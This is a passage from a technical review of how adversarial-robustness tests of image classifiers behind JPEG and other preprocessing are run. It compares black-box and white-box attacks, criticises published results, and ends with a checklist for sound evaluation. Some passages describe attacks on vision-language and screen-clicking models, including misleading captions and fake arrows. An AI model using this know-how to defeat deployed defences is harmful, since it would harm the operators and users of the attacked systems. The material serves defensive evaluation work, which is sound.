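| P-RGF with tiles | any wrong class | 0.05, about 13/255 | 10,000 | scores and a surrogate's gradient | 64.0% success |
| HopSkipJump, preprocessor-aware | any wrong class | none; smallest ℓ2 change | 5,000 | labels and knowledge of JPEG | mean distance 1.5 |

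The JPEG quality also varies, from 60 in the HopSkipJump row to 75 for SPSA and GenAttack.

Some comparisons are still possible, because an attack that succeeds in one setting also succeeds in any easier one. An adversarial example within 2/255 is also within 38/255, and an image classified as a chosen wrong class also counts as an untargeted success. We can therefore compare SPSA and GenAttack as untargeted attacks with a budget of 38/255, where SPSA's result implies 0% accuracy and GenAttack's implies that at least 89% of the attacked images are misclassified. These results are consistent and don't show that either attack is stronger. They also don't show how well GenAttack would perform at 2/255 or how well SPSA would perform with random targets.

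An attack that fails in one setting also fails in harder ones, but a different attack may succeed. P-RGF failed on 36% of images at 13/255. QuEry Attack failed on 0.5%, with less than half that perturbation budget and no surrogate. Its query limit was higher, but its median was only 311 queries. Unless the networks or the compression differed greatly, most of the images on which P-RGF failed had adversarial examples that it missed.

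The query limit can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Half of GenAttack's successes needed fewer than 23,822 queries. SPSA uses 16,384 queries on its first step, so a limit of 25,000 would stop it after that step and probably make it look much weaker than GenAttack.

Suya and colleagues show how unequal knowledge distorts such rankings. ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate models, had appeared to beat Square Attack, which uses none. They gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could, by trying transfer first and searching only on the images that did not transfer:

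| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | 100% | 117 |

The same problem arises when an attack that uses knowledge of the preprocessor beats one that doesn't. The comparison measures how much that knowledge helps, not which search method is better.

Attacks that use more information are not always better. Suya and colleagues found that when the target returned only the top class and its score, their adapted Square Attack mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. A fair test of a score-based attack should therefore compare it with label-only attacks.

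They also recommend comparing attacks at equal running time instead of equal iterations, and reporting local running time alongside the number of queries. This makes sense for transfer attacks, whose computation all happens on the attacker's machine. For an attacker who pays per query, the number of queries usually matters more, though running time can decide between attacks that need about as many queries as each other.

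The review is wrong to call gradient estimation "illogical" for non-differentiable models, because SPSA estimates gradients and succeeds against JPEG. An evaluator who followed the review's advice would leave out one of the attacks most likely to expose the defence's weaknesses.

### An attack with too few queries

Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, tested JPEG on scanned letters, invoices, advertisements and similar documents. Their networks sorted 240 × 240 images into 16 categories. They ran SPSA for 20 steps with 40 perturbations per step, which is about 1,600 queries if each perturbation took two. Uesato and colleagues' limit was roughly a thousand times higher. The cosine similarity between each gradient estimate and the true gradient was only about 0.015.

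The table compares SPSA with MIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps with momentum. The figures are the accuracy left:

| Network | No attack | SPSA | White-box MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 90.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet with JPEG | 86.8% | 79.1% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 39.7% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-50 with JPEG | 86.1% | 47.9% | 3.2% |

The last column shows that nearly all of the documents still had adversarial examples when JPEG was used to protect EfficientNet, even though SPSA found almost none. The SPSA column alone therefore greatly overstates JPEG's protection. The paper's table gives the budget as 0.02, but its text gives 0.10 for the SPSA results. If the text is right, SPSA looks even weaker, because it failed with five times the budget of the white-box attack.

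The results on both networks fail to measure JPEG's effect, but for different reasons. On the ResNet-50, SPSA was too weak even without a preprocessor, as the 39.7% shows, and JPEG added only eight points to that figure. On EfficientNet, SPSA worked nearly perfectly without JPEG but almost stopped working with it. An evaluator who had tested the attack only on EfficientNet without JPEG would have had no warning of this failure.

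White-box attacks can mislead in the same way. Fronteau and colleagues also tried a preprocessor that averages the three colour values of each pixel. The documents were already black and white, so this left the original images unchanged, and averaging is easy to differentiate. Yet EfficientNet's accuracy under BIM, which takes repeated gradient steps without momentum, rose from 0.0% to 76.9%. With momentum, accuracy was 16.8%, so at least 60 of those 77 points came from the attack's failure. With JPEG, accuracy was 17.6% after a single gradient step but 78.8% after twenty steps of BIM, and an iterative attack doing worse than a single step is a standard sign of gradient masking.

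Transfer attacks again gave the opposite result. The plain EfficientNet had 83.6% accuracy on adversarial images generated from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, while the JPEG version had 72.0%. Depending on the attack, JPEG seemed to make the same network much more robust or somewhat less robust. The test images were documents, so these percentages do not carry over to ImageNet photographs, but small-batch SPSA is just as easy to misuse on ImageNet.

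### Compressing attacks that have already finished

Like the label-only studies that preprocessed finished images, many tests of realistic preprocessing compress an adversarial image only after the attack has ended. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, did this with 150 cat photographs per attack, aiming to have a ResNet classify each cat as a dog. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1 and counted an image as having survived JPEG if its confidence fell by less than 0.05:

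| Attack | Median loss of confidence | Lost less than 0.3 | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 89.33% | 18.67% |
| Square Attack | 0.50 | 26.67% | 15.33% |
| SimBA | 0.50 | 4.00% | 2.00% |
| SimBA with cosine patterns | 0.50 | 4.67% | 1.33% |

ECLIPSE, their own attack, blurs its estimated gradients, which produces coarse changes that JPEG tends to keep. It is far ahead in the middle column, but it stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, and an image that falls from 0.5 to 0.25 may no longer count as a dog. In the last column, it leads Square Attack by 28 images to 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

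The figures show what happens to an adversarial image when a site compresses it on upload. They don't measure how robust the compressed pipeline is, because an attacker could run JPEG on each candidate before submitting it, or continue until the confidence was well above 0.5. QuEry Attack included JPEG compression in its search from the start and almost never failed, although its goal was easier.

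The practice continues with newer vision models. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attacks Jev, a model that answers questions about an image with a probability, a choice, a score or a box instead of text. The attacks are visible edits, such as misleading captions, fake arrows and rotations, with no bound ε on the size of the change. A search guided by Jev's answers chooses the details of each edit.

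Zeng and colleagues then applied JPEG, median filtering, resizing and colour quantisation to attacks that had already succeeded. Each stopped between 17.77% and 28.00% of them. Median filtering stopped the most, but it also spoiled 13.89% of the boxes that Jev had drawn correctly on unaltered images. They did not adapt the attacks to the preprocessing, which they list as a limitation. Adapting would have taken few queries, since the search needed a mean of only 7.2 per image and could have run again with the filter in place. Median filtering would therefore probably stop fewer than 28% of adapted attacks.

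Small bounded changes are much more fragile in this kind of test. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked models that decide where to click on a screenshot, with a budget of 16/255. Fixed JPEG compression or blurring of the finished images cut untargeted success from 73–75% to 13–21%. They label this test non-adaptive too. The attack was white-box and blur is differentiable, so they could have included the blur in the gradient with almost no extra computation.

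### Checks for a sound measurement

Each of these checks would have caught at least one of the errors above.

1. Send every query through the complete pipeline. Compressing finished images measures how fragile they are, as in the tests on cats and on Jev. The images should also be real 8-bit files, with the distance measured on the saved file. Otherwise a quarter of a level can turn into a whole one, as may have happened with JPEG on CIFAR-10.

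2. Run the same attack, with the same settings, on the bare classifier. If that survives as well, as the document ResNet-50 did with 39.7% accuracy, the attack is too weak to measure anything. Passing this check is not enough, because SPSA passed it on EfficientNet and then failed behind JPEG.

3. Tune the probe size separately for each pipeline and report the strongest result. For rounding, the range should reach at least half a rounding step or the size of the budget, whichever is smaller. The 2019 benchmark used 0.001 throughout.

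4. Raise the query limit until accuracy stops falling, and plot the whole curve. Suya and colleagues saw one transfer attack rise from under 20% success to nearly 80% when they let it run longer. A flat curve is reassuring only after the probe has passed the previous check, because an attack whose probes never register also produces one.

5. Add an attack with more access. This can be BPDA if the evaluator has the model, or a preprocessor-aware query attack if not. If it does much better, its result is the one to quote for robustness, and the weaker attack's result describes only the cost of attacking. On EfficientNet with JPEG, this check lowers the figure from 79.1% to 6.7%.

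6. For a random pipeline, try wider probes and repeated queries, and judge the final image on fresh random draws. RSE's 79.7% under NES came from an attack that did neither of the first two.

7. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, including those run at smaller budgets. Colour averaging would then score at most 16.8% on the documents instead of 76.9%. The same rule removes impossible results such as QuEry Attack's, in which more images survived behind JPEG at 12/255 than at 6/255.

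8. Test enough images to support the comparison. Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 images and 8 with 150. ECLIPSE's lead over Square Attack in survival was 3.3 points, with 150 images each.

9. State the goal, the norm, the budget with its scale, the query limit, what each query returned, the preprocessor's settings and the accuracy without an attack. A reader of the document study cannot tell whether SPSA had a budget of 0.02 or 0.10, and a reader who sees only "JPEG, 89%" cannot tell that GenAttack had 19 times SPSA's budget and a harder goal.
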